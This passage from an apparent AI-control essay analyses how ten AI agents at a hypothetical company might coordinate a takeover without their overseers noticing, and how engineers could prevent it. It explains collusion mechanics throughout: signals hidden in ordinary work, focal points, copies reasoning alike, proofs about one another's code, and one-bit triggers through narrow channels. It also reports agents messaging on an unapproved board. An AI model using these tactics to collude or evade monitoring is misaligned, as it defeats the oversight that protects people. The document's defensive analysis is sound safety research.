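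These figures hold only if every agent is willing and knows what the signal means, and if messages get lost independently. Repeating a signal wouldn't help if the company had closed the channel altogether. But dropping some messages at random achieves little, and the company may do better to read them. Suppose one agent sends the signal directly to each of the other nine, five times each. If overseers read one message in ten and recognise a signal when they see one, they have a better than 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 45. If the agent sends each signal only once, their chance is about 61 per cent. Unreliable channels can therefore help by making conspirators send more messages, as long as people can understand the messages. If superintelligent agents can hide a signal in ordinary work, repeating it adds almost no risk of being caught.

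How much confidence two agents need before acting also depends on whether they share the loss if one of them fails. In the electronic mail game, an agent that stays out loses nothing if the other acts alone. But two copies that both want more forests in the world might count one's failure as equally bad for both. Morris and Shin show that this lowers the threshold. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 20, it falls from two-thirds to two-fifths. In the version with automatic confirmations, a coding agent that gets no confirmation is still almost 50 per cent sure that the notice arrived, which is now enough for it to act. The agents could also solve the problem by committing beforehand to act on a signal, if they could make the commitment binding. Because copies with a shared goal need less confidence to act, closing a channel partway should be less useful against them than against agents with competing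 interests.

High confidence may still not be enough for a complicated plan. Morris and Shin describe two generals who want to meet somewhere along a street. Both prefer the bar at one end in dry weather and the restaurant at the other end in wet weather, but they can choose any point in between. If the weather is common knowledge, they can always meet at the better place. If it is only common p-belief, then however close p is to 1, the only stable arrangement is to meet at the same place whatever the weather. The result depends on a continuous range of choices, so it doesn't carry over directly to agents that choose whether to rebel. But it suggests that agents without a shared source of information might find it easier to agree on a fixed plan than on one that adapts to events. Engineers could exploit this by changing passwords and network connections at short notice.

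A group can also have common knowledge without exchanging any messages. Halpern and Moses observe that processors can have it from the start if everyone who sets them up supplies the same information and the processors can all count on that. Drivers have common knowledge of what a red traffic light means because nobody gets a licence without learning it. Training might give AI agents common knowledge in the same way. If all ten had learned to act when the monitoring system failed, and each knew that the others had learned this too, the failure would serve as the signal, and the company would have no message to intercept.

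## Coordinating without exchanging messages

If training can give the ten agents a signal in advance, they may be able to coordinate even when every channel between them is closed. Without such a signal, each agent has to work out what the others will do.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can often coordinate without talking if each knows that the other is trying to. He asked a group of students when and where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two of them couldn't arrange it beforehand. Any time and place would work if both chose it, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. A choice like this, which each party expects the other to make because it stands out, is called a focal point.

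Suppose a coding agent and a server agent both want to rebel but have no way to communicate. Each looks for a place to leave a note that the other might find, and both choose the oldest unused file on the main server. They now have a channel that the engineers didn't know they needed to close. The agents might also coordinate without notes if each decided that midnight on New Year's Eve was the obvious time to act because hardly any staff would be working.

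Agents can use a focal point to settle when and where to act, but not to learn whether the others are willing. Schelling's students could assume that the stranger wanted to meet them. The coding agent doesn't know whether the server agent wants to rebel, and if the server agent doesn't, the note in the old file is evidence against the coding agent.

### How often language models make the same choice

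Large language models, the kind of AI behind most current agents, match one another's choices much more often than people do. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) put 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a positive number, to 301 people and 16 models. One group of people only had to give a valid answer. A second group could earn a bonus by giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and a third by giving a different one. Each model answered each question 50 times under each of the three sets of instructions, with no memory of its other answers. The table gives the chance that two answers matched.

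| Pair | No reason to match | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models gave similar answers even when they had no reason to, but they changed their answers to suit the task. When asked for any positive number, they chose 1 about 6 per cent of the time. When they had to match a partner, they chose it 79 per cent of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average.

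These figures are for pairs, and larger groups match less often. On a question where two copies match 72 per cent of the time, three copies answering independently would all match at most 61 per cent of the time, and ten at most 19 per cent. Two copies of the most uniform model matched 92 per cent of the time, and at that rate ten copies would all match at most 66 per cent of the time.

A takeover may also require agents to do different things. Copies are worse at that, because two copies with the same information tend to reach the same answer and have nothing to show which should give way. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that their partners were running the same model, then had them play single rounds of various games without communicating. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric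 Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone). Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. Some smaller models did well when both players had to choose the same action but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different ones.

The company's agents would often avoid this problem because they have different jobs. A coding agent and a server agent don't need to discuss which one should plant the security hole and which should open the connection.

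Sinishaw and colleagues also tested groups of four to six agents, but only with the 11 smaller models, because running the other two would have cost too much. When each agent had three actions, most models scored below zero in nearly every game. They did best in a game that resembles a takeover, in which nobody gets a reward unless enough agents on each of two teams do their part. With two actions, every model scored above zero in that game, and the best score was 0.59. With three, the best score was 0.24 and some models fell slightly below zero. Small models can apparently handle a simple choice between joining and staying out, but do much worse when there is a third option. The strongest current models might do better.

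Models can also miss what people find obvious. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When people had to pick the same option as a partner from Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, they mostly chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, although the researchers had shuffled the order. More reasoning didn't reliably help. One model often wrote a longer justification and still chose the first option. But when the researchers recommended choosing the option least like the others, the models mostly chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States.

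So engineers could make focal points harder to find by showing each agent its files and tasks in a different order. They would also have to be careful with instructions that all ten agents share, since one sentence about what to prefer when in doubt might be enough to lead them to the same choice.

### Copies that make the same decision

Agents built alike may also make the same decision about whether to rebel. In the earlier example, the plan needed all ten agents. If each of an agent's nine partners decided independently and was 90 per cent likely to join, the chance that all nine would join was about 0.39. With a gain of 10 from success and a loss of 20 from failure, joining has an expected value of 30 × 0.387 − 20, or about −8.4, so a willing agent stays out.

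Now suppose the other nine are copies that always choose alike. Either all nine join or none do, so the chance that they all join is 0.9, and joining is worth 30 × 0.9 − 20 = +7. Joining has become worthwhile only because the nine can no longer refuse separately. Each is no more willing than before, and they haven't exchanged any messages.

That calculation treats the other nine agents' decision as fixed, whatever the tenth does. But if the tenth is also a copy, its own decision is evidence about theirs. If it decides to join, it can expect the others to join too, so joining is worth the full 10.

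Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason in this way. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that gives it most reason to expect a good outcome, even if the action doesn't cause that outcome. According to causal decision theory, it should consider only what its action causes. The difference matters most when the copies start out obedient. A causal reasoner that sees only an even chance of the others joining values joining at −5 and stays out. An evidential reasoner that is sure all ten will choose alike still values joining at 10. Ten evidential reasoners could therefore go from obedience to revolt without any outside trigger.

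Some current models reason evidentially. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each model was told how similar it was to its partner, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, often on the grounds that it had no control over its partner's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity and never at 100. The models' written reasoning was mostly about getting the best result for themselves and rarely about their partner's welfare.

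Kundu and colleagues also describe this kind of reasoning mathematically. If one agent changes its strategy, each of the others makes the same change with probability *b* and otherwise carries on as before. An arrangement is stable if, given this, no agent expects to gain by changing its strategy. When *b* is 0, a stable arrangement is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, the agents are exact copies, and the only stable arrangements are those that give them the most they could get by all doing the same thing.

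Suppose the ten agents all obey and one considers rebelling. If each of the others would independently follow with probability *b*, the plan succeeds with probability *b*⁹, so rebelling is worthwhile only if *b* is above about 96 per cent. For a plan that needs two agents, the threshold is 67 per cent. Kundu and colleagues prove that when similar agents fail to reach the best common strategy, they lose at most a fraction 1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹ of the range between an agent's best and worst payoffs, where *n* is the number of agents. At 90 per cent similarity, two agents can lose at most a tenth of that range, but ten could lose as much as 61 per cent. In the experiments, cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players.

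Copies of one model won't always be 96 per cent alike. Each of the company's agents has its own instructions and has read different files, and a reviewer that has just seen an engineer catch a planted hole may be more cautious than one that hasn't. Agents can also be wrong about how similar they are. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the researchers told them the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses. An agent that overestimates how similar it is to the others might start a rebellion that nobody joins, which would be dangerous but would also warn the staff.

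### Many systems that see the same opportunity

Agents might also act together because the same opportunity appears to all of them at once. Christiano argues that this could make many systems fail simultaneously. While a takeover is impossible, every agent that wants power has good reason to behave well, since people or other agents would stop it and correct the problem. A joint takeover becomes possible for all of these agents at once, so if the most capable systems share the same fault, they may all stop behaving well at about the same time.

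At the company, this might happen when managers give the server agents permanent access to the backup systems. Each agent can then see that the staff can no longer restore the servers, and that the other agents know this too. All ten agents have perfect records up to that point, but the records are little help in predicting what the agents will do next, because a patient disloyal agent would have behaved the same way as a loyal one.

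Ordinary training could make the problem worse. Suppose an agent tampers with a server log, and the company trains its agents not to do that. They may learn to be honest, or they may learn to avoid only the kinds of misbehaviour that people are likely to catch. Christiano doesn't think anyone can predict which they will learn. If the company trains away every small failure, it may be left with agents that misbehave only when the attempt is big enough to succeed. He regards small, local failures as valuable evidence. If the danger is real, he expects researchers to be able to demonstrate it fairly clearly in the laboratory first.

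The agents might disagree, though, about when the opportunity has come. An agent that acts alone in March, while the others are waiting for June, would probably get caught. People can make such disagreements more likely by not announcing changes in their defences to all the agents at once. Better still, they can keep a way to restore the servers that doesn't depend on any of the agents, so that the opportunity never arises.

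### Agents that can read one another's code

An agent that could read another's code might not have to guess what it would do. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this possibility in 2004 under the name program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. Neither gains by submitting a different one, because the other's program would then defect.

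*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces this program back to work from the 1980s and calls the resulting cooperation brittle, because it requires both players to submit exactly the same program. An extra space in one player's program would make both players defect.

A more flexible program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It may seem that two such programs would wait for each other for ever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, solves the problem with a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate":

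1. If the statement were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each would therefore cooperate, which would make the statement true.
3. The programs can prove steps 1 and 2 by reading each other's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, they can then prove that both cooperate, and so they do.

Programs that rely on proofs in this way can cooperate even if they aren't identical, so two developers could design theirs separately.

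A program can also run the other program to see what it does. To avoid simulating each other endlessly, each program can cooperate outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise run the other and respond to the result. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 steps on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that this stops working with more players. If each of ten programs has to simulate the other nine, every simulation starts eight or nine more on average, and the number grows exponentially. The programs could avoid this if they all used the same random numbers and so stopped at the same depth. Denying the agents a shared source of randomness might therefore make this method harder for large groups.

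Yudkowsky claims that sufficiently advanced AIs could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code. He imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals and expects them to cooperate with one another but not with humanity. He argues that people couldn't take part in these agreements because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He also thinks a group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent. In that case, using them to check one another would achieve very little.

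AIs that develop gradually under human laws might continue for a while to treat those laws as the obvious basis for cooperation, including with people, because established rules make good focal points. But AIs that can reach reliable agreements without people can also agree on new rules, and they would have reason to do so once they no longer needed human cooperation.

### Whether neural networks could do the same

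The company's agents are neural networks, unlike the short programs in these proofs. Their behaviour depends mostly on their weights, which nobody knows how to read in detail, and another AI may find them just as hard to read. The agents also have no explicit utility functions, meaning formulas that score every possible outcome. Two agents with such formulas could agree to build a successor that maximises a weighted average of them, but the company's agents can't make this agreement because they have no formulas to average.

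This is a serious objection to any claim that today's agents could prove things about one another, but it is weaker when the agents are copies of the same model. An agent can easily check that another has the same weights by comparing two files, without understanding what the weights do. It would also have to compare the instructions and information each has received, but that is still much easier than understanding how a neural network works.

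Agents also don't need proof. In the example, an agent joins if it is two-thirds sure of success, and it might become that sure by testing. Without contacting the reviewer itself, a coding agent with access to the reviewer's model could describe a thousand invitations to a conspiracy and count how often the model accepted. Like people who test models, the agent could be misled, because a model that suspects a test may not answer as it would act. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies agents that see only a measure of how different they are from each other, which can be enough for them to cooperate.

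Agents that can't merge their goals could still divide what they win, with each taking control of certain machines, or they could together design a new system to enforce their agreement, simple enough for all of them to check. Building one in secret would be hard for agents whose work people can follow. Superintelligent agents might manage it, and they might also learn to read neural networks far better than people can. So the objection is strongest for agents that are only somewhat superhuman and come from different developers.

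The company can keep its agents from reading one another's weights, but this needs some care because the server agents run the machines that store the weights. If one of the models is open-weight, meaning its developer has published its weights, any agent with internet access can download and study it.

### Using different models

One countermeasure is to avoid running all ten agents on the same model. Agents from different developers can't rely on having identical weights, are less likely to have learned the same secret signal in training, and have less reason to assume that the others will decide as they do.

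Suppose copies of one model always choose alike, different models choose independently, and each agent expects its own copies to choose as it does. Suppose also that each model is willing to join with probability 0.9. If the company uses three models, the chance that the other two will join is 81 per cent, and joining is worth +4.3. With five models the chance that the other four will join is 66 per cent, and joining is worth about −0.3. The company would therefore need five models to make a plan that needs all ten agents unattractive. If the plan needed only three agents, even ten unrelated models wouldn't be enough, since the chance that two others join is again 81 per cent.

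Models from different developers are not really independent, however, because they learn from much of the same text. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, using different models instead of copies of one model reduced matching from 72 to 53 per cent, still well above the 31 per cent for people. Buying from another developer doesn't remove a focal point such as the number 1, because it comes from the culture that all the models learned from.

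Kundu and colleagues measured the similarity of five models from four developers by comparing their answers to questions about moral choices, personality and decision theory. The scores ranged from 62 to 99 per cent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models mostly cooperated when the researchers told them their similarity scores on moral choices or personality, but almost always defected when the scores came from a test of expert knowledge, on which their answers differed much more. How alike two models appear therefore depends heavily on what they compare, and agents looking for a reason to cooperate might be able to choose a comparison that makes them look similar.

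Models also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. This was more common when the two shared a developer or architecture. It was also more common among more accurate models, so using different models may become less effective as models improve. Some of the similarity may be superficial. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model.

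Shared mistakes in exams are only weak evidence about rebellion. Tests of cooperation are more relevant, and different developers' models seem to differ more on them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models behave alike when they compete but differ in how they cooperate. A company choosing models to check one another could test for such differences instead of assuming that two brands will differ enough.

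If one model is much better than the rest, using several models also means giving some jobs to weaker agents. A weaker reviewer is less likely to resemble a strong coding agent and side with it for that reason, but it is more likely to miss a vulnerability the coding agent has planted.

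## Restricting channels, memory and shared information

Buying agents from several developers makes them less likely to reach the same decision independently, but two very different models that can communicate could still arrange a rebellion in a few messages. So the company also has to limit what its ten agents can send one another, what they can remember and what they can find out.

### What people can withhold

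Agents would use direct messages to find willing partners, propose a plan, revise it and exchange promises. The company can't cut off all messages, because the coding agents have to tell the reviewers what they changed, but it can replace free text with a form. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, give the example of an AI insurance agent that passes on a claim number, a policy number, a date and an amount instead of a paragraph. They recommend forms mainly because agents misread one another's prose and because software can check a form for missing entries. But forms also leave little room for conspiracy, since a reviewer that can send only "approve" or "reject" and a list of line numbers will struggle to explain a new plan.

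An agent can also influence another by changing something the other later reads. Reid and colleagues count any such route as a link between agents, and note that agents working for different employees may interact through shared documents, calendars and code. At the company, the code is one such route. Nobody can remove it, but engineers can control who writes to it and who reads it. They can also give each group of agents its own storage, so that no shared file gives all ten common knowledge.

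Engineers can map these routes. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) does this formally, with agents as points and possible influences as arrows. In its model, agents can collude only if a chain of arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. If ten agents are all connected, engineers have 45 pairs to worry about. Splitting the agents into two separate groups of five reduces this to 20, but a single log file that both groups can use brings it back to 45. The map misses any route the engineers fail to list, and it leaves out agents that make matching choices with no link between them.

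Taking away memory between tasks makes it harder to carry out a plan that spans several tasks, and harder to reward or punish a partner. Suppose a coding agent and a reviewer can each do the other a favour that costs 1 and is worth 3 to whoever receives it. If both do so, each gains 2 per exchange. An agent that takes the favour without returning it gains 3 once, and after that its partner stops helping. If δ is the chance that each exchange will be followed by another, returning favours is worthwhile when

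2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3,

which means that δ must be at least one-third. If neither agent can remember the last exchange, its partner can't respond to a betrayal, so each does better by refusing every time. Shuffling the agents and changing their names has a similar effect, because an agent that remembers a betrayal can't tell who committed it.

To remove an agent's memory, the company has to stop it from leaving notes in any file it will read again. Even that doesn't remove what it learned in training. If the company trains the next version of its agents on records of their past work, some of what they did together may remain in the weights.

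People can also withhold information about the other agents. An agent that doesn't know how many others exist, or what they control, will find it hard to choose partners or judge whether a plan would work. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) suggest giving each agent a different, partly overlapping view of events. If one agent then fails to do what another expected, the second can't tell whether the first broke their agreement or saw something different. Reporting results late, or only as totals, also makes betrayal harder to detect.

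Regulators already use this approach on people. When container shipping companies signalled price rises to one another through public announcements, the European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions. Sealed bids also make collusion harder, because a member of a bidding ring can undercut the others before they find out.

Agents can work out some of what people withhold. For example, a reviewing agent that sees code arriving all night will conclude that another agent is writing it. Telling an agent to keep a secret is less reliable than not giving it the secret, because agents often reveal private information when they explain their actions, as Reid and colleagues point out. An agent can also reveal information by refusing to answer.

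Blocking agents' access to outside networks removes possible accomplices, places for an agent to copy itself, and meeting places the company doesn't control. Engineers can cut any internal link they know about, but they can restrict links to a supplier's agents only by contract, and they may have no control over what agents do on the open web. If a company limits internal messages but lets every agent post on public websites, the agents can still coordinate through the channel it controls least.

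### Forbidden, monitored and absent channels

The company can restrict a channel by telling agents not to use it, by watching it, or by making sure it doesn't exist. An instruction works only if the agents are inclined to follow it, so it is a form of motivation control. Monitoring works if the monitor recognises a problem and somebody acts in time. The third method depends on neither good motives nor good judgement, but the engineers have to be right that the channel doesn't exist. Carlsmith compares oversight to the guards in a prison and fixed defences to the bars.

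Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relies heavily on monitoring for its own agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automatic monitor checks every action by agents on the company's most-used internal platform before it takes effect. The company analysed more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system looks for problems that develop more slowly, including across several agents. It flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

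That is one flagged record in 2,000, so people depend on the software to put the right 50 at the top. If a conspiracy is spread over many records that each look harmless, they may all rank too low for anyone to review. These figures show that a developer can check agents' actions on a very large scale, but not how many conspiracies it would miss, since nobody knows how many there were to find.

Monitoring a channel has one advantage over removing it, because monitoring can produce evidence. If a coding agent invites a reviewer to join a plot over a channel that people read, those people learn that the agent wanted to plot. Without the channel, they may never find out. Agents without an official channel may also look for an unofficial one that nobody is reading. In July 2026, for example, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unapproved board.

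A ban makes monitoring more effective. If the company has forbidden all communication between coding agents and server agents, a single message between them is a reason to investigate, even if nobody can tell what it means. The same message would attract no attention if the ten agents were sending one another thousands of ordinary messages a day.

### Why a very narrow channel can still start a plan

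Forms and message limits reduce how much information agents can exchange, but a group that has already agreed on a plan needs very little. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that agents with the same preferences can coordinate by having one announce what it will do and the others follow. If they all know the plan already, the announcement only has to signal when to begin, which requires one bit, the amount of information in a yes-or-no answer.

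If a channel carried one bit a day, the ten agents could use it to start an agreed plan within a day. If they had agreed on a numbered list of a thousand plans, they could pick one in ten days, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Sending a new plan one page long would take more than five years, since a page has about 2,000 characters and English text needs roughly one bit per character even with very good compression. Narrowing a channel therefore hinders agents in making new plans far more than in starting plans they have already agreed on.

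A channel is hard to narrow below one bit while agents still work together. A code reviewer has to be able to approve or reject code, and any choice between two permitted answers can in principle carry a bit. Even removing the channel may not prevent coordination. Hammond and colleagues note that two systems' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. An event that all ten agents notice, such as a power cut, could therefore replace the signal.

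How well restrictions work depends mostly on whether the agents ever had a chance to agree on a plan. They may have discussed it before the company restricted their messages, learned it in training, or worked it out separately because they are copies of one model. Restrictions are more useful if they apply from an agent's first day of work. If the company imposes them later, it should also clear the agents' memories and remove any files where they could have stored a plan. Clearing memories won't help against a plan that the agents learned in training or can work out again.

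The agents also can't use a one-bit signal to find out who is willing to take part, bargain over what each will get, or rehearse. If an engineer moves the backups to another building, they can't easily agree on a new plan, though each may guess how the others would adapt. Carlsmith thinks it may be possible to set things up so that even a superintelligent agent would have to collude with its overseers without communicating and succeed at the first attempt, which should at least make success less likely. He wouldn't rely on this, though, because such an agent may find ways to collude that people haven't thought of.

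Narrow channels help the company most if its agents need to discuss a lot before they can act. Somewhat-superhuman agents may need to if they have never met, have different jobs and face a system that changes every week. Copies that can each work out the same detailed plan are less likely to need much discussion.

### What isolation costs

Companies run many agents to get work done faster, and isolating the agents can slow that work down. Suppose ten agents run into the same software fault at different times, and each would need three hours to find the cause. If the first to solve it can tell the others before they start looking, the company loses about three hours of work instead of thirty.

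The possible savings from sharing grow with the number of agents, and so does the number of links to control. According to Mint, Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents had been doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform the previous month. That many agents form about 450 million pairs. If they worked in separate teams of ten, only about 135,000 pairs could communicate directly. This would make a large conspiracy much harder to organise, but one team's discovery would not reach the other 2,999 teams without some way to pass it on.

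The figure doesn't show how much those agents gain from working together, since thirty thousand agents could all be doing unrelated jobs. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries in mid-2026 and found that most had multiple agents but rarely connected them deliberately. Coding was an exception, because coding agents often start helpers to work on parts of a task in parallel. Even these helpers may not need to talk to one another if they report to one coordinating agent.

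When agents have to work together, a lack of information can make them fail. Reid and colleagues cite a study that attributed roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to poor coordination, including agents that withheld information or didn't ask for clarification. Hammond and colleagues trained one driving model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. These were versions of GPT-3.5, so the results are weak evidence about current models. But even a more capable agent wouldn't automatically know which convention its partner had learned, and if the two can't communicate, they may have no way to find out in time.

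Isolating agents can also improve their work. Agents that see one another's answers tend to move towards agreement, even when the majority is wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the other answers until each agent has given its own, and shortening the record of past discussion. If the company's three reviewers work separately, their opinions are more independent, at very little extra cost, and a coding agent that has persuaded one reviewer still has to persuade the others.

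In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the researcher Eric Drexler argues that most of the restrictions are good engineering anyway. He expects developers who want reliable answers to use several different systems to propose solutions and others to criticise them. They will limit communication between systems to avoid unwanted dependencies, give each system only the information its task requires, and use fixed models that carry no history from one problem to the next. He concludes that people can prevent deceptive collusion even among superintelligent systems used this way.

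Drexler's argument is more convincing for systems that answer questions than for agents that do ongoing work. An AI reviewer can assess a proposed design without access to the author's identity or its own past reviews. But an agent that maintains a server needs a record of what it changed yesterday, and two agents repairing the same fault each need information about what the other is doing. Drexler would break large projects into small tasks for specialised agents and leave people to choose between plans. This may work well, but a company would have to organise its business around it, and a competitor might get more done with agents that remember everything and communicate freely.

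That competitor would put the company under pressure to relax its restrictions. Carlsmith similarly notes that monitoring all of an AI's outputs in depth puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. The pressure would be hard to resist because each exception looks small. A shared folder saves the staff hours this week, while the risk it adds is uncertain, lies in the future and falls largely on people outside the company. If every firm had to restrict the same roles, none would lose customers to a rival by doing so, though someone would have to check that they all complied.

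Developers already make some sacrifices for safety. Mint reports that in a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development computing power for safety work. For research done by AI agents, the share was about 12 per cent. These figures cover all kinds of safety work and don't include what agents might have achieved with fewer restrictions. They still suggest that a leading developer can devote a noticeable share of its computing power to safety and remain competitive.

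Isolating agents may also weaken other defences. Idowu and colleagues warn that restrictions on communication could prevent an agent from reporting a conspiracy, and could scatter the evidence across systems that are expensive to monitor. The company can avoid the first problem by letting each agent contact staff directly, through a channel that no other agent can read or block.

### When cooperation among AIs helps people

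A more basic objection is that people often benefit when AIs cooperate. A patient's assistant and a clinic's booking agent have to exchange information to arrange an appointment. An agent that finds a security hole should be able to warn other companies' agents before an attacker uses it.

Cooperation could matter even more in a serious conflict. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AIs could search through far more possible settlements than people can, act as mediators and monitor whether each side keeps to the agreement. They also describe simulations in which AIs failed to cooperate. In one set, language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution, and even the best model prevented collapse only 54 per cent of the time. In another, models controlled eight countries, and all five models tested escalated conflicts to some extent, even from a neutral start. These experiments used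 models from 2024 or earlier in artificial settings, so current models might do better. But the results give some reason to doubt that preventing AIs from conspiring is enough to keep them from fighting each other.

A blanket ban on communication between AIs could stop them from coordinating a takeover but make war between them more likely. If two powerful AIs each feared an attack by the other, they might avoid a war by negotiating and checking that both were keeping the agreement. Many people would die as bystanders in such a war. If people had cut every channel between the AIs, each might decide that it was safer to strike first.

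Two AIs that are good at making peace may also be good at making deals at people's expense. The same skills and channels serve both purposes, so training AIs to be generally more cooperative could increase the risk of collusion. People need to be able to understand an agreement, object to it and stop it. The two AIs could negotiate in front of representatives from both sides, with nothing taking effect until the representatives approve. This gives people real control only as long as they can understand what they are approving.

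The best reply to the objection is to restrict communication only where collusion would be most dangerous. Reid and colleagues recommend separating duties, as human organisations do, so that nobody can both start an important action and approve it. For AI agents, the separation has to cover communication as well as permissions, because a reviewer that takes instructions from the coding agent it reviews isn't independent.

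The company could let the four coding agents talk freely among themselves, and the three server agents do the same. The three reviewers would work alone, and agents with different jobs would communicate only through forms. Of the 45 pairs of agents, 9 could then talk freely. The coding agents and the server agents would each need to solve a fault only once as a group, but each reviewer would have to solve it alone. The fault would take fifteen hours of work in total, compared with three if all the agents could share the solution and thirty if none could. But a plot that needed one agent of each type would have to go through the forms.

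This works only if the company has judged correctly how many agents a takeover needs and what each can do. If a coding agent also has permission to deploy code in an emergency, the four coding agents, which can plan together freely, may no longer need the server agents. The company would have to review the boundaries whenever it gave an agent new powers. It would also have to avoid giving one agent certain combinations of jobs, even when doing so would be cheaper.

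Some roles are sensitive in any deployment. An agent that tests a new model for dangerous behaviour should not have a private channel to that model, and an agent that can restore backups should not receive messages from agents that can delete them. A clinic's booking agents need far fewer restrictions, provided they can't reach anything more important than the appointment book.

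## Giving each AI a reason not to join, or to report

Restrictions on communication sometimes fail, and agents that work together need some channels anyway. So the company also has to consider what an agent would do if another agent invited it to join a conspiracy. If the agent expects to do better by refusing, or by telling the staff, the plot may fail even when every message gets through.

### When collusion doesn't pay

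Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people could get trustworthy answers from a group of superintelligent systems without being able to trust any one of them. He listed five conditions that make collusion fragile. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* he added a sixth, on communication, and claimed that such conditions can make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested AI:

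- The plot needs many members, so there are more agents that might refuse or report it.
- It fails unless every member takes part, so one refusal is enough to stop it.
- The members have different histories and aims, and some have the job of finding fault with others, so they are less likely to want the same thing or to decide alike.
- They can exchange information only through a few limited channels, which makes it hard to agree on a plan.
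- Each decision is a one-off and the others can't see most of what an agent does, so they can't reward loyalty or punish betrayal.
- They lack shared knowledge of the circumstances that matter, so none can be sure that the others see the same opportunity.

Limits on channels, memory and information make a plot hard to arrange. After an agent has received an invitation, the chance that somebody will reveal the plot still depends on the number of members, their differences and the effect of a single refusal.

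Suppose the company asks one group of AIs to design a new login system, and they hide a weakness in it. Five critics from different developers then review the design. If the engineer in charge rejects the design as soon as one critic demonstrates the weakness, the designers need all five critics to keep quiet, whereas under a majority vote they need only three.

A lone critic therefore protects the company only if the engineer can check what it reports. If one critic logs in without a password, it has proved that the design is flawed, even if the other four find nothing wrong. But if its argument is too difficult for any human to follow, the engineer can't tell whether the critic is honest or faulty. Acting on every objection would also waste time on sound designs. If each of the five critics wrongly objects to one sound design in ten, independently of the others, 41 per cent of sound designs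 will draw at least one objection, and the engineer may soon start to ignore critics that object alone.

### How quickly a plot leaks

Suppose each member of a plot has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. If the members decide independently, the chance that nobody reports is 0.98ⁿ, where *n* is the number of members. If they are all copies that decide alike, the chance stays at 0.98 however many members there are.

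| Members | Chance of secrecy, independent decisions | Chance of secrecy, identical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 13% | 98% |
| 1,000 | about 2 in a billion | 98% |

Using a few different models helps only a little. If the thousand members come from five models, and copies of each model always decide alike, the plot depends on five independent decisions and stays secret 90 per cent of the time. Drexler accepts that people may have to treat several copies as a single source of information.

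Conspirators can also keep the group small. If three agents are enough, the plot stays secret 94 per cent of the time, however many other agents the company employs. A larger workforce may help the conspirators, since it gives them more candidates to choose from. Drexler's first condition depends on how many agents a plot needs, and hiring more agents doesn't change that number unless the company also divides the work so that no small group can do much damage.

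The risk of a leak can also deter agents from joining. An agent that gains 10 from success and loses 20 from failure has to be at least two-thirds sure of success to join. If every agent that doesn't report joins, a 2 per cent chance of each one reporting deters agents only when the plot needs at least 22 members. That chance has to be above about 4 per cent to deter a plot that needs ten members, and above 18 per cent for one that needs three.

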